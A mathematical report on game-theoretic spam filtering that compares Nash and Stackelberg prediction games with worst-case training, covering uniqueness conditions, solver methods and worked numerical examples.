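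Exactly opposed losses can meet the curvature requirement only if they are linear. If $\ell_G=-\ell_L$, then $\ell_G''=-\ell_L''$, and since the requirement also makes the two second derivatives equal, both must be zero everywhere. This leaves only losses such as $\ell_L=-yf$ and $\ell_G=yf$. A linear loss is a poor measure of error, because the learner can offset one badly misclassified email by correctly classifying another with a needlessly large score.

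For curved losses that are exact opposites, the 2009 paper has a different result. The game is still not zero-sum, because each player has a regulariser that the other does not pay for. But the learner's choice stays the same if one subtracts the transformation cost from the learner's cost, since the learner has no control over it, and the same goes for the generator and the learner's regulariser. After both changes the costs are exact opposites. Brückner and Scheffer show that if such a game has a unique equilibrium, it is the worst-case solution for the combined cost

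$$\theta_0=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_L\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_L\Omega_L-\rho_G\Omega_G$$

They compute it by alternating the generator's best response with one descent step by the learner. The generator is still penalized for every change it makes, unlike the opponent in the worst-case methods of Globerson and Roweis. The result does not guarantee that the equilibrium exists or is unique, because the generator's cost function may no longer be convex.

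The curvature requirement is the most restrictive part of the corrected theorem. Brückner and colleagues call it crucial and suggest meeting it, when the learner's loss depends only on $yf$, by giving the generator the same loss with the sign of the score reversed. This works only if the loss has the same curvature at $z$ and $-z$, because reversing the sign moves the curvature at one point to the other. The logistic loss meets this condition, but the squared hinge loss $[1-yf]_+^2$, which the 2009 paper had listed as suitable, does not.

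Brückner and colleagues interpret the bound on the regularisers as a sensible precaution. When the data generator can change its data easily, meaning $\rho_G$ is small, future mail looks very different from the training sample. The learner should then trust that sample less, and the bound requires a larger $\rho_L$.

### Nash logistic regression

In Nash logistic regression, both players have the logistic losses from the start of this report, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$ for the learner and $\log(1+e^{f})$ for the senders, with squared distances as regularisers. Both losses have the same curvature at every score and for both labels:

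$$\ell_L''(z,y)=\ell_G''(z,y)=\frac{1}{(1+e^{z})(1+e^{-z})}$$

The sum of their slopes depends on the kind of mail. For spam it lies between −1 and 1. For legitimate mail the two losses are identical, so their slopes add up instead of cancelling, and the sum approaches 2 when the filter gives a legitimate email a very high score. Hence $\tau$ is below 1. The learner's regulariser, half the squared length of $w$, has curvature $\lambda_L=1$. The transformation cost averages over the emails, so $\lambda_G=1/n$. Inserting these values gives

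$$\rho_L\,\rho_G\;\ge\;n\,c_L^{\top}c_G$$

If every email matters equally to both players, all the cost factors are $1/n$, so $c_L^{\top}c_G=1/n$ and the condition becomes $\rho_L\rho_G\ge1$. Brückner and colleagues used $\rho_G=8$ in most of their experiments with this method, so the guarantee holds there only if $\rho_L$ is at least 0.125.

Unequal cost factors can move the bound in either direction. In a sample that is half spam, the bound falls to 0.36 if the provider puts 90% of its weight on legitimate mail and the senders put 90% of theirs on spam. It rises to 1.64 if both put 90% on legitimate mail. The guarantee is thus easier to obtain when the players put their weight on different emails.

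Legitimate mail accounts for most of the bound, even with equal factors. In the 2009 spam experiments, the generator could change only spam. Under that rule, the same proof with logistic losses would require a product of only 1/8 for a sample that is half spam, compared with 1 in the 2012 model.

### The Nash support vector machine

Because the slope of the logistic loss is never exactly zero, every email in the sample has some influence on the equilibrium filter. An ordinary support vector machine ignores emails that it already classifies well enough, but its hinge loss has a kink, where the second derivative does not exist. Brückner and colleagues therefore designed a smooth substitute, the trigonometric loss, which joins two straight lines with a piece of a cosine curve:

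$$\ell(z,y)=\begin{cases}-yz&\text{if } yz<-s\\[2pt]\dfrac{s-yz}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi}{2s}\,yz\Big)&\text{if } |yz|\le s\\[6pt]0&\text{if } yz>s\end{cases}$$

The positive number $s$ sets the width of the curved part. Outside that part, the loss behaves much like the hinge loss. The curvature is symmetric around zero, so the sender can use the same loss with the label fixed at −1. This gives the Nash support vector machine. Its condition is almost the same as before, $\rho_L\rho_G>n\,c_L^{\top}c_G$. The inequality must be strict because $\tau$ can reach 1 here, while for the logistic loss it only approaches 1. With equal cost factors and the value $\rho_G=2$ that Brückner and colleagues chose for this method, $\rho_L$ must exceed 0.5.

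### Two ways to compute the equilibrium

In the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues, the players kept replying to each other in a cycle. The corrected theorem makes it possible to avoid such cycles, because a positive definite pseudo-Jacobian also guarantees that certain smaller steps lead to the equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues give two methods for reaching it this way.

The line-search method measures how far a pair of actions is from equilibrium by asking how much the players would still save by changing their minds. For current actions $(w,\dot x)$ and alternatives $(w',\dot x')$, the Nikaido-Isoda function adds up the savings each player would make by switching alone:

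$$\vartheta_r(w,\dot x,w',\dot x')=r_0\big[\theta_L(w,\dot x)-\theta_L(w',\dot x)\big]+\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i\big[\theta_G(w,\dot x)-\theta_G(w,\dot x^{(i)})\big]$$

In $\dot x^{(i)}$, only email $i$ is replaced by its alternative. Let $V(w,\dot x)$ be the largest value this sum can reach over all alternatives. $V$ is never negative, because every player can keep its current move, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Finding the equilibrium therefore means minimising the single function $V$.

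In each round the algorithm finds every player's best alternative and tries moving all players the whole way from their current actions to those alternatives. If that does not reduce $V$ by enough, it tries a fifth of the way, then a twenty-fifth, and so on. The positive definite pseudo-Jacobian guarantees that some step in this direction reduces $V$. Simply trading best responses omits this test, so both players always go the whole way and may overshoot repeatedly. The 2009 paper already used a version of this method, though the theorem meant to guarantee its convergence was the flawed one.

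The extragradient method follows the pseudo-gradient instead of solving for best responses, and it takes a precaution against another kind of circling. Suppose that the learner's cost is $w \cdot x$ and the generator's is $-w \cdot x$, so that the only equilibrium is at $(0,0)$. If both players repeatedly move downhill by half the slope of their own costs, each step takes them about 12% farther from the equilibrium. The extragradient method uses that step only to find the slopes at the point it would reach. The players then move from their original position by half of those slopes, which brings them about 10% closer to the equilibrium.

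For the prediction game, Brückner and colleagues choose the step length more carefully. From the current point $a$, the computer takes a trial step to a point $\bar a$ and calculates the pseudo-gradient $g_r(\bar a)$. Monotonicity ensures that the plane through $\bar a$ perpendicular to $g_r(\bar a)$ separates $a$ from the equilibrium, which may lie on the plane itself. The computer then moves from $a$ to the nearest point on that plane, which brings it closer to the equilibrium. If the new point lies outside the allowed actions, the computer replaces it with the nearest allowed one.

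Both methods would be impractical if they worked directly with words. One of the collections in the experiments has 541,713 distinct features, so the generator's action for 400 emails would need about 217 million numbers. Brückner and colleagues let both players use only weighted combinations of the training emails. Each changed email then needs 400 numbers, and the whole action needs 160,000. With squared distances as regularisers, neither player gains by leaving this set, because at any point in it the gradients of both players' cost functions are also combinations of the training emails.

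The computation is still slow. The line search usually needs only a few rounds, but each requires solving several optimisation problems, and the search took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary classifier. Each round of the extragradient method takes little computation, but the method often needed several thousand rounds. Brückner and colleagues could not say which method is faster.

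### Restarting from random points

When the conditions hold, both methods converge to the same equilibrium wherever they start. Brückner and colleagues tested this and then weakened the regularisation. For each setting they drew 400 emails at random from an email provider's collection, ran the extragradient method from a random starting point until it converged, and ran the line search on the same emails from a different starting point. They measured the distance between the two filters and repeated the procedure ten times. The cost factors were equal, so the guarantee required $\rho_L\rho_G\ge1$. They tried $\rho_G$ values of 1, 4, 16 and 64.

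With a product of 2 or exactly 1, the two methods always agreed to within machine precision. They also agreed in every repetition with products of 1/2 and 1/4, which violate the bound twofold and fourfold. With weaker regularisation, some runs did not converge and others moved towards different equilibria. In the paper's text, these failures occur at violations by factors of 8 and 16, but the plot legend lists products of 1/16 and 1/64, which are violations by factors of 16 and 64. The 2011 preprint and Brückner's thesis contain the same discrepancy. On either reading, fourfold was the largest violation at which the methods agreed in every repetition, and nothing between fourfold and eightfold was tested.

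Agreement between ten pairs of runs does not prove that there is only one equilibrium, and Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that a second one may exist but be hard to find. The bound is stricter than necessary because their proof treats every email as if its slopes could add up to 2, although for spam the sum stays below 1. Using the correct limit for each kind of email lowers the required product from 1 to 0.625 when half the sample is spam.

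A game with one legitimate email and one feature suggests what goes wrong when the product is smaller. Its equilibrium is unique for every original value of the feature as long as the product is at least 1/4. Below 1/4, if the feature starts at zero, the learner and the sender can get the email delivered with either a positive weight and a negative feature or a negative weight and a positive feature. Both want delivery, but the filter blocks the email if they act on different combinations. The 1/4 threshold matches the fourfold limit in the restart test, but this may be a coincidence, since a game with 400 real emails is far more complicated.

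The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, although Brückner's thesis calls them necessary at one point. A game that violates them may have one equilibrium or several, and the theorem does not determine which. A learner who wants weaker regularisation than the guarantee allows can restart the solver from several points, as in the test, and treat differing solutions as a warning that the game may have more than one equilibrium.

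Later researchers also used Rosen's condition, with mixed success. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) uses it to prove that an approximate version of a game with several learners has exactly one equilibrium, in which all the learners choose the same model. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) derives sufficient conditions from it for players who randomise, but describes tight conditions as challenging to find. *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems* (2023) studies a game outside prediction in which the condition does not hold in general. The condition held in every numerical test for one class of systems, but the paper proves uniqueness for that class only with two players and leaves the general case as a conjecture.

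## The learner moves first: Stackelberg prediction games, 2011

A spammer can test a filter by sending variants of a message to its own account and seeing which ones arrive. It then doesn't have to guess what the filter does, as the Nash prediction game assumes it must. Brückner and Scheffer took up this case in 2011. They list three conditions under which the Nash filter is the learner's best choice: the sender also plays the equilibrium, the game has only one equilibrium, and the sender knows nothing about the filter before writing the mail. If any of these fails, they can guarantee nothing about the Nash filter, and they think the learner may be unwise to use it.

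The 2011 paper still cites the flawed uniqueness theorem of 2009, so the case against relying on the Nash filter was stronger than the paper suggests.

Their alternative, the Stackelberg prediction game, lets the data generator see the filter before changing the data. The other assumptions, set out in Brückner's thesis, are that the learner knows both cost functions and both sets of allowed actions, and that each player minimises its own cost.

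### A rule for ties

Write $R(w)$ for the set of the generator's best responses to the filter $w$. The learner solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\dot D\in R(w)}\ \theta_L(w,\dot D)\qquad\text{where}\qquad R(w)=\arg\min_{\dot D}\ \theta_G(w,\dot D)$$

Worst-case training has the same form, except that the maximum runs over every change the generator could make. In the Stackelberg game it runs only over the changes that are best for the generator, so the maximum matters only when several changes tie for best.

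The three-word filter from the start of this report can produce a tie. Suppose the sender can add or delete only whole words. For the message "winner, free", adding "meeting" and changing nothing both give the sender a loss of 2.58 when $\rho_G$ is about 4.53. The learner's loss is 0.08 if the sender changes nothing and 1.31 if the sender adds "meeting". Under Brückner and Scheffer's rule, the learner assumes a loss of 1.31.

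This is the pessimistic rule. Under the optimistic rule, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Salas (2025) explains in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* that the problem is ill-posed without a tie-breaking rule, because the leader's cost at a tie has no definite value. He also gives an example in which the pessimistic problem has no exact solution. The same thing happens in the table of two filters when the learner may choose at random. Its expected loss approaches 0.5 as the probability of filter B falls towards 0.5. But at exactly that probability the sender is indifferent, so under the pessimistic rule it chooses X and the learner's loss is 2.5.

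### Why the general problem is hard

Even checking whether a changed sample is the generator's best response to a filter means solving the generator's optimisation problem. Jeroslow proved in 1985 that bilevel problems are NP-hard even if every objective and constraint is linear. According to *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025), even recognising whether a given point is a local optimum of such a problem is NP-hard. The paper also proves that the pessimistic version is NP-hard.

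*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the set of solutions the leader has to search, which is often non-convex and may be disconnected. In Salas's example, the leader picks a number $x$ and the follower picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $-xy$. The follower chooses 0 for every negative $x$ and 1 for every positive $x$, so a tiny change in $x$ can move $y$ from 0 to 1.

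Brückner and Scheffer think the main obstacle to solving prediction games is the limits on what the sender can write. If a feature has to stay between 0 and 1, the sender's best response may change smoothly with the filter until it reaches a limit, then abruptly stop changing. This puts a kink in the learner's objective, which methods based on slopes handle badly. The usual remedy replaces the follower's problem with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at an optimum under mild assumptions. Brückner and Scheffer object that methods of this kind work only on small problems and do not always reach even a local optimum.

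### One number for each email

They therefore remove the limits. Their theorem assumes that every list of numbers is the feature list of some possible email, and that the generator's loss is convex in the score with a continuous slope. The transformation cost is the average squared distance, as before. With $x_i$ and $\dot x_i$ again standing for feature lists, the generator's cost is a sum with one term for each email, so it can treat each email separately:

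$$\min_{\dot x_i}\ c_{G,i}\,\ell_G\big(w^{\top}\dot x_i,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_G}{2n}\,\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2$$

The squared distance makes this function strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, where its gradient is zero:

$$c_{G,i}\,\ell_G'\big(w^{\top}\dot x_i,y_i\big)\,w+\frac{\rho_G}{n}\,(\dot x_i-x_i)=0$$

Solving for the changed email gives

$$\dot x_i=x_i+\tau_i\,w\qquad\text{with}\qquad\tau_i=-\frac{n\,c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}\,\ell_G'\big(w^{\top}\dot x_i,y_i\big)$$

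Every email moves along the weight vector $w$, because a change at right angles to $w$ would add to the sender's penalty without changing the score. The slope of the generator's loss determines the size and sign of the step $\tau_i$, which is negative if the sender wants a lower score. Each email has its own $\tau_i$, which is unrelated to the constant $\tau$ in the uniqueness theorem.

The new score is $w^{\top}x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2$. Putting it into the learner's cost leaves an optimisation problem with a single level:

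$$\min_{w,\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(w^{\top}x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{where}\quad \tau_i=-\frac{n\,c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}\,\ell_G'\big(w^{\top}x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)\quad\text{for every }i$$

In the three-word filter, $\|w\|^2=15.5$. Suppose that all cost factors are $1/n$, the sender has the logistic loss and $\rho_G=1$. For the message "winner, free", the equation gives $\tau_i\approx-0.237$. The feature for "winner" changes from 1 to about 0.64, "free" from 1 to about 0.76, and "meeting" from 0 to about 0.83, which lowers the score from 2.5 to −1.17. The sender's total cost is 0.70, compared with 0.81 for the best change in whole words. As in the Nash game, allowing fractions of words makes the sender somewhat stronger than a real one. Brückner's thesis therefore calls the result a relaxed version of the bilevel problem.

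The relaxation also makes the tie rule irrelevant. Several emails may share the same best feature list, but they all get the same score, so the sender's choice among them does not affect the learner. The thesis uses the optimistic rule in its general definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium and the pessimistic rule for prediction games, but under the theorem's assumptions both give the same filter.

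The Stackelberg game needs much less computation than the Nash game. If the learner writes $w$ as a weighted combination of the training emails, a sample of 400 emails gives 800 unknowns: 400 weights and 400 steps. In the Nash algorithms, the generator's action alone required 160,000 numbers.

The problem is still not convex in $w$ and the steps together. Brückner and Scheffer solve it by sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly builds a quadratic approximation of the problem around the current point and moves towards its solution. This requires the learner's loss to have two continuous derivatives and the generator's loss to have three. The solver searches for a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, which in practice means a local solution at best, so a better filter may exist. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium only for the global solution, which later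 methods such as that of Wei and colleagues can find when the losses are squared errors.

### Exactly opposed losses

The choice of the generator's loss determines what kind of learning problem is left. Brückner and Scheffer work out three cases, beginning with a generator that wants whatever the learner does not: $\ell_G=-\ell_L$, with the same cost factors for both players. The theorem does not apply here, because the two losses cannot both be convex unless they are linear. They return to the bilevel problem, where the generator now solves, for each email,

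$$\max_{\dot x_i}\ c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(w^{\top}\dot x_i,y_i\big)-\frac{\rho_G}{2n}\,\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2$$

They then replace the penalty on distance with a limit. The generator looks for the change that hurts the learner most within a ball around the original email, and the learner minimises the loss at that worst point. The generator's best response is now the learner's worst case, so the two levels merge. With the hinge loss, this is an older worst-case method, the support vector machine for invariances of Teo and colleagues, with a ball as the set of allowed changes. That method is therefore a special case of the Stackelberg game.

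The exchange is exact for any one filter, but not for training as a whole. With the hinge loss and equal cost factors, a generator penalized for distance either leaves an email alone or moves it by $\|w\|/\rho_G$. The matching ball therefore grows with the learner's weights, whereas worst-case training normally fixes the ball's size in advance. This gives a learner facing the original penalty an additional reason to keep its weights small.

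### A sender who always wants a lower score

In the next case, the generator's loss is the score itself, $\ell_G=f$, whatever the true class of the email. For such a sender, any reduction in the score is an improvement. The slope is 1 everywhere, so $\tau_i=-n\,c_{G,i}/\rho_G$, and the score of email $i$ falls by

$$\kappa_i=\frac{n\,c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}\,\|w\|^2$$

If the learner uses the hinge loss, it has to satisfy the following constraints on the original emails, where $\xi_i\ge0$ is the loss that remains:

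$$w^{\top}x_i\ \ge\ 1+\kappa_i-\xi_i\quad\text{for spam}$$

$$-w^{\top}x_i\ \ge\ 1-\kappa_i-\xi_i\quad\text{for legitimate mail}$$

An ordinary support vector machine requires a margin of 1 on both sides. Here the margin is $1+\kappa$ for spam and $1-\kappa$ for legitimate mail if the generator's cost factors are equal. Li and Shawe-Taylor had proposed a support vector machine with uneven margins in 2003 for sorting Chinese documents. In their version, the user sets the unevenness directly, while in the game it follows from $\rho_G$, the cost factors and the length of $w$. As $\rho_G$ grows, changes are penalized too heavily to be worthwhile, $\kappa$ goes to zero and the model reduces to an ordinary support vector machine.

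The margin is smaller for legitimate mail than for spam because, in the model, honest senders rewrite their messages too. With equal cost factors, spam and legitimate mail move by the same step. Brückner and Scheffer find the uneven margins intuitive because spam varies a great deal and legitimate mail hardly changes, but their model doesn't quite support this reading.

That expectation can make the filter block legitimate mail. In the three-word filter with $\rho_G=10$, $\kappa$ is 1.55, so the model assumes that the sender of a legitimate email with a score of 0.5 will bring the score down to −1.05, and the email adds nothing to the learner's loss. If the sender doesn't change the email, as most honest senders wouldn't, the filter blocks it. Giving legitimate mail smaller cost factors $c_{G,i}$ reduces the problem, since $\kappa_i$ shrinks with them.

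The formula for $\kappa$ also shows what a learner gains by anticipating the sender's reply. At $\rho_G=10$, the reply lowers the score of the spam message "winner, free" from 2.5 to 0.95, and the filter still blocks it. If the learner doubles all its weights, the original score doubles to 5, but the reduction quadruples to 6.2, and the message gets through with a score of −1.2. A filter with large weights looks more certain on old mail but is easier to evade. In a Nash equilibrium, the learner takes the changed emails as given, so it ignores this effect.

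This version is non-convex only because of the constraints for legitimate mail. The term $\kappa_i$, which is proportional to $\|w\|^2$, makes the spam constraints stricter, which keeps the set of allowed solutions convex. It has the opposite sign in the constraints for legitimate mail and loosens them. If the sender could change only spam, the problem would be convex and any local solution would be global.

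### A sender who is content once the mail arrives

A linear loss rewards the sender for lowering a score that is already far below zero. The logistic loss $\ell_G=\log(1+e^{f})$ levels off there. Its slope is $1/(1+e^{-f})$, which is close to 1 for an email that the filter firmly blocks and close to 0 for one that it firmly accepts. The step now has to satisfy

$$\tau_i\Big(1+e^{-w^{\top}x_i-\tau_i\|w\|^2}\Big)+\frac{n\,c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}=0$$

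There is no simple formula for $\tau_i$, but each filter determines exactly one value for every email, and that value changes smoothly with the filter. If the learner's loss is convex and has two continuous derivatives, standard software can handle the problem.

This sender treats the two kinds of mail differently even if all the cost factors are equal. With $\rho_G=10$ again, the sender with the linear loss lowers the scores of both the spam message (2.5) and a legitimate message with the words "free" and "meeting" (−2.5) by 1.55. The sender with the logistic loss lowers the spam message's score by 1.21 but the legitimate message's by only 0.11, because the legitimate message is already getting through. The logistic version therefore fits Brückner and Scheffer's description of honest senders much better than the linear one, and it performed best of the three in their spam-filter tests.

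### What commitment removes

Because the sender reacts to a filter already in place, the learner doesn't need the game to have a unique Nash equilibrium. If two filters are equally good for the learner, it can release either. The restrictions of the corrected uniqueness theorem are also unnecessary, so the players' losses may have different curvatures, and the regularisers need only be positive. For instance, the learner could use the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$ while the sender has the logistic loss.

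The counterexample to the 2009 theorem, which has a single spam email, shows the difference commitment makes. In its three Nash equilibria, the learner's total cost is about 0.36, 0.15 and 0.025. If the learner picks the filter from the equilibrium where its cost is lowest, but the sender changes the email as in the one where it is highest, the learner's cost is 0.49. If the learner commits first, it chooses a weight of about 0.15 and its cost is 0.022. The sender then responds to that weight, so the two can't act on different equilibria.

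This is below all three Nash costs. The learner could always commit to the filter from any Nash equilibrium, and when the sender has only one best response, as it does here, the sender would respond as it does in that equilibrium. Commitment can therefore match the best Nash outcome and may improve on it, provided that the learner is right about the sender.

### What the learner still has to know

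The model assumes that the learner knows the sender's loss, its cost factors and $\rho_G$, and that the sender replies with the change that minimizes its cost. Many later algorithms have kept these assumptions. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) assumes that the attacker has exactly one best response to each defence, which also rules out ties. *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (2023) notes that many methods need the follower's cost function, and proposes one that does not.

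Even a single number like $\rho_G$ is hard to estimate. Brückner tried to do so for Nash logistic regression by training on the oldest 2,000 emails of each collection and checking the filter on the next 2,000. The choice of $\rho_G$ made almost no difference to accuracy on those emails but mattered much more on later mail. He concluded that the parameter is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from after the change, which a learner who moves first does not have.

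The squared distance is a further assumption about the sender, and Brückner and Scheffer's derivation depends on it. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, argue that it suits text poorly. Modern language software represents a text as a list of numbers whose direction reflects its meaning, so the angle between two texts may be a better measure of how far a message has changed. They reworded a spam email so that its warning that the reader's account "has been compromised" became a warning that it "is in danger". The new version got past a simple filter, and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 means the same direction. A string of meaningless letters gave the sender an even lower loss, but its similarity was only 0.735. Since cosine similarity is not convex, it cannot replace the squared distance in the 2011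 method. Benfield and colleagues instead let the sender make any change as long as the similarity stays above a threshold, such as 0.9, and keep the pessimistic rule for ties.

An earlier model by the same group does not require convexity at all. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), the sender chooses how often each word occurs, and a smooth approximation of random sampling turns these frequencies into emails. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues prove that the sender can have several best responses. However, the responses in their proof are different settings that generate the same email, so the proof does not show that the choice between best responses can change the learner's loss.

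They compared this model with the 2011 method on emails from 1993 to 2007 and on Amazon product reviews, training on the oldest 2,000 of each. On the emails, the new model did better in every year from 2003 with at least one of the amounts of generated data they tried. On the reviews, the 2011 method was ahead from 2004 to 2006, and the new model matched or beat it from 2007, again with at least one amount. A learner would have to choose that amount in advance, so the comparison somewhat favours the new model. The results also depended heavily on where the solver started. The 2011 method avoids this difficulty on the sender's side by making the sender's best response unique.

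## How equilibrium solutions differ from worst-case training

If a prediction game is zero-sum, it hardly matters which of the solutions described so far the learner adopts, because the Stackelberg filter and the filter in any Nash equilibrium are the same as the worst-case filter. Modelling the data generator's goals therefore helps only if the game is not zero-sum. Whether a game is zero-sum is not always obvious from its cost functions.

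### Zero-sum games in disguise

Suppose the data generator's cost is $\theta_G=-\lambda\theta_L+\mu$, where $\theta_L$ is the learner's cost, $\lambda$ is positive and $\mu$ is any number. The two costs need not add up to zero, but both players choose as they would in a zero-sum game, because rescaling a player's costs or adding a constant does not change its preferences.

In a strictly competitive game, any change in the two players' strategies either leaves both expected payoffs the same or raises one and lowers the other. Robert Aumann stated in 1987 that all such games are zero-sum for a suitable choice of payoff units, but he gave no proof. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved this for two players who can randomise.

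One of the two proofs by Adler and colleagues first rescales the learner's costs and the generator's gains so that both tables run from 0 to 1. Strict competition forces the two tables to have their 1s and 0s in the same cells. Suppose the tables differ elsewhere, and take the cell where they differ most. By mixing the rows and columns of a cell containing 1 and a cell containing 0, the players can make the learner's expected cost equal to its entry in the chosen cell. Strict competition then makes the generator's expected gain equal to its own entry there. The average difference between the tables under this mixture would then equal the largest difference. But the average includes a cell where the tables agree, so it must be smaller. This contradiction shows that the rescaled tables are identical.

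*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extended the theorem to any convex sets of actions, provided that the payoffs are linear in each player's own action. A filter's score $w^{\top}\dot x$ is linear in both $w$ and $\dot x$, but its logistic loss is not linear in either. In the games of Brückner and colleagues, however, neither player randomises, so only the ranking of outcomes matters, and a generator with the cost $-\theta_L^3$ would behave exactly like one with the cost $-\theta_L$.

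A transformation cost is enough to end strict competition, as it did in the game of Dalvi and colleagues. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, introduced a wider class that allows for such private costs. A game belongs to it if there are positive numbers $u$ and $v$ such that

$$u\,\theta_L(w,\dot D)+v\,\theta_G(w,\dot D)=h(w)+g(\dot D)$$

In these games, the weighted sum of the costs splits into a part that only the learner controls and a part that only the generator controls. Moulin and Vial showed that these are exactly the games in which a mediator, using any of a broad range of coordination schemes, cannot improve on an equilibrium where both players give every action a positive probability.

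The table of two filters at the start of this report fails the condition. For each player, adding the two costs on one diagonal and subtracting the two on the other removes any term that depends on only one player's choice. The result is 0 for the learner ($2+1-0-3$) and −2 for the sender ($0+0-1-1$), and no positive multiples of these add up to zero. The game is therefore not equivalent to a zero-sum game, even though its worst-case and Nash filters are the same.

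### What private costs change

Exactly opposed losses with private costs do meet the condition. Let the learner pay $\ell+h(w)$ and the generator $-\ell+g(\dot x)$. The Nash equilibria are then those of the zero-sum game with payoff $\ell+h-g$, the combined cost from Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 paper. A learner who moves first faces a different problem:

$$\text{zero-sum:}\quad \min_w\max_{\dot x}\ \big[\ell(w,\dot x)+h(w)-g(\dot x)\big]$$

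$$\text{Stackelberg:}\quad \min_w\ \ell\big(w,\dot x(w)\big)+h(w)\quad\text{where}\quad \dot x(w)\in\arg\max_{\dot x}\ \big[\ell(w,\dot x)-g(\dot x)\big]$$

The generator responds to any given model in the same way in worst-case training and in the Stackelberg game. But the zero-sum objective used in worst-case training counts the generator's effort, $g$, as a gain for the learner, whereas the learner's objective as Stackelberg leader does not.

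Squared loss with one feature shows how much this matters. Let the model predict $wx$ for a data point with true value $y$, and call the error $r=wx-y$ the residual. The generator moves $x$ by $\delta$ to maximise $(r+w\delta)^2-\gamma\delta^2$. If $w^2<\gamma$, its best shift is $\delta=wr/(\gamma-w^2)$, which stretches the residual to $r/(1-w^2/\gamma)$. The two objectives become

$$\ell-g=\frac{r^2}{1-w^2/\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell=\frac{r^2}{(1-w^2/\gamma)^2}$$

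The Stackelberg objective squares the factor by which the zero-sum objective multiplies $r^2$, so it penalises large weights more heavily. If $w^2$ exceeds $\gamma$, the generator gains without limit by moving further. Take two data points with $x=1$ and true values of 0 and 2, set $\gamma=4$ and leave out the learner's regulariser:

| Training method | Weight $w$ | Mean squared error after the generator's reply |
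|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1 | 1.78 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.764 | 1.45 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.612 | 1.40 |

Most of the improvement comes from taking the generator into account, and the order of moves adds little. The order has no effect if a fixed limit on changes replaces the cost $g$, because both problems then reduce to worst-case training.

### Where the goals diverge

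Brückner and colleagues note that players with opposed losses may still not be exact opponents, because their cost factors can differ. This difference matters less if the transformation cost is a sum of separate terms, one per email, as the squared distance is. The generator then decides about each email independently, so multiplying its total cost for email $i$ by $c_{L,i}/c_{G,i}$, as in the uniqueness proof, makes the losses exact opposites without changing any decision. The Nash equilibria are therefore those of a zero-sum game in which the transformation cost for email $i$ is multiplied by $c_{L,i}/c_{G,i}$. This lowers the transformation cost for emails that matter more to the sender than to the provider, so a worst-case method with one limit for all emails allows for too little change in them.

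Differences between the provider's and the sender's cost factors matter more when the sender can't make every change. Suppose a sender has time to rewrite only one of two emails, and either rewrite would do the same damage to the filter's score. The provider puts 90% of its weight on one email, and the sender puts 90% on the other. A hostile opponent would rewrite the email that matters more to the provider, while a sender who wants mail delivered would rewrite the other one.

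In Nash logistic regression, the players have identical losses on legitimate mail, so no change of units can turn their shared interests there into a conflict. The legitimate message with the words "free" and "meeting" has a score of −2.5 under the three-word filter, which gives the learner a loss of 0.079. At $\rho_G=1$, a sender who wants the message delivered lowers the score to −3.14, and the learner's loss falls to 0.042. An opponent that faces the same penalty for changing the message but wants to maximise the learner's loss raises both the score and the loss to 13. Such a large change is possible only because the model lets the feature for "meeting" go below zero. Even so, a learner who trains against this opponent gives up accuracy elsewhere to protect mail that nobody is attacking. The uneven-margin classifier has the opposite fault, since it relies on honest senders to lower their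 scores.

Some games are nearly zero-sum. *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines a class of these games and solves them as a sequence of zero-sum problems, which takes fewer gradient calculations than treating them as general monotone games.

### A regression example

Brückner and colleagues call the worst-case assumption overly pessimistic when the players' costs are not opposed. Worst-case training can also ignore the direction in which the data will move. Suppose that a learner predicts $wx$ for a single data point with $x=1$ and true value 1. The data generator wants the prediction to be 2, as the seller of a house might want a high valuation, and pays $2(\dot x-x)^2$ for changing $x$. The costs are

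$$\theta_L=(w\dot x-1)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_G=(w\dot x-2)^2+2(\dot x-1)^2$$

Ordinary training fits the original point exactly with $w=1$. Worst-case training against shifts of up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction minimises $(|w-1|+\varepsilon|w|)^2$. If $\varepsilon<1$, reducing $w$ from 1 increases the first term by more than it decreases the second, so worst-case training also chooses $w=1$.

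Setting the slope of $\theta_G$ to zero gives the generator's reply:

$$\dot x(w)=\frac{2w+2}{w^2+2}$$

Against $w=1$, the generator moves $x$ to 4/3. The prediction rises to 4/3 too, and the squared error is 0.111.

A learner who knows the generator's goal can choose the weight that makes the prediction correct after the generator replies. The condition $w\,\dot x(w)=1$ becomes $w^2+2w-2=0$, so $w=\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$. With this weight, the model predicts too low a value for the original data, but the generator corrects the error in pursuing its own goal by moving $x$ from 1 to 1.366. This move lowers the generator's cost from 1.61 to 1.27 and the learner's from 0.072 to 0, whereas no move in a zero-sum game could help both players.

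This pair of actions is both a Nash and a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the learner has already reached its lowest possible loss.

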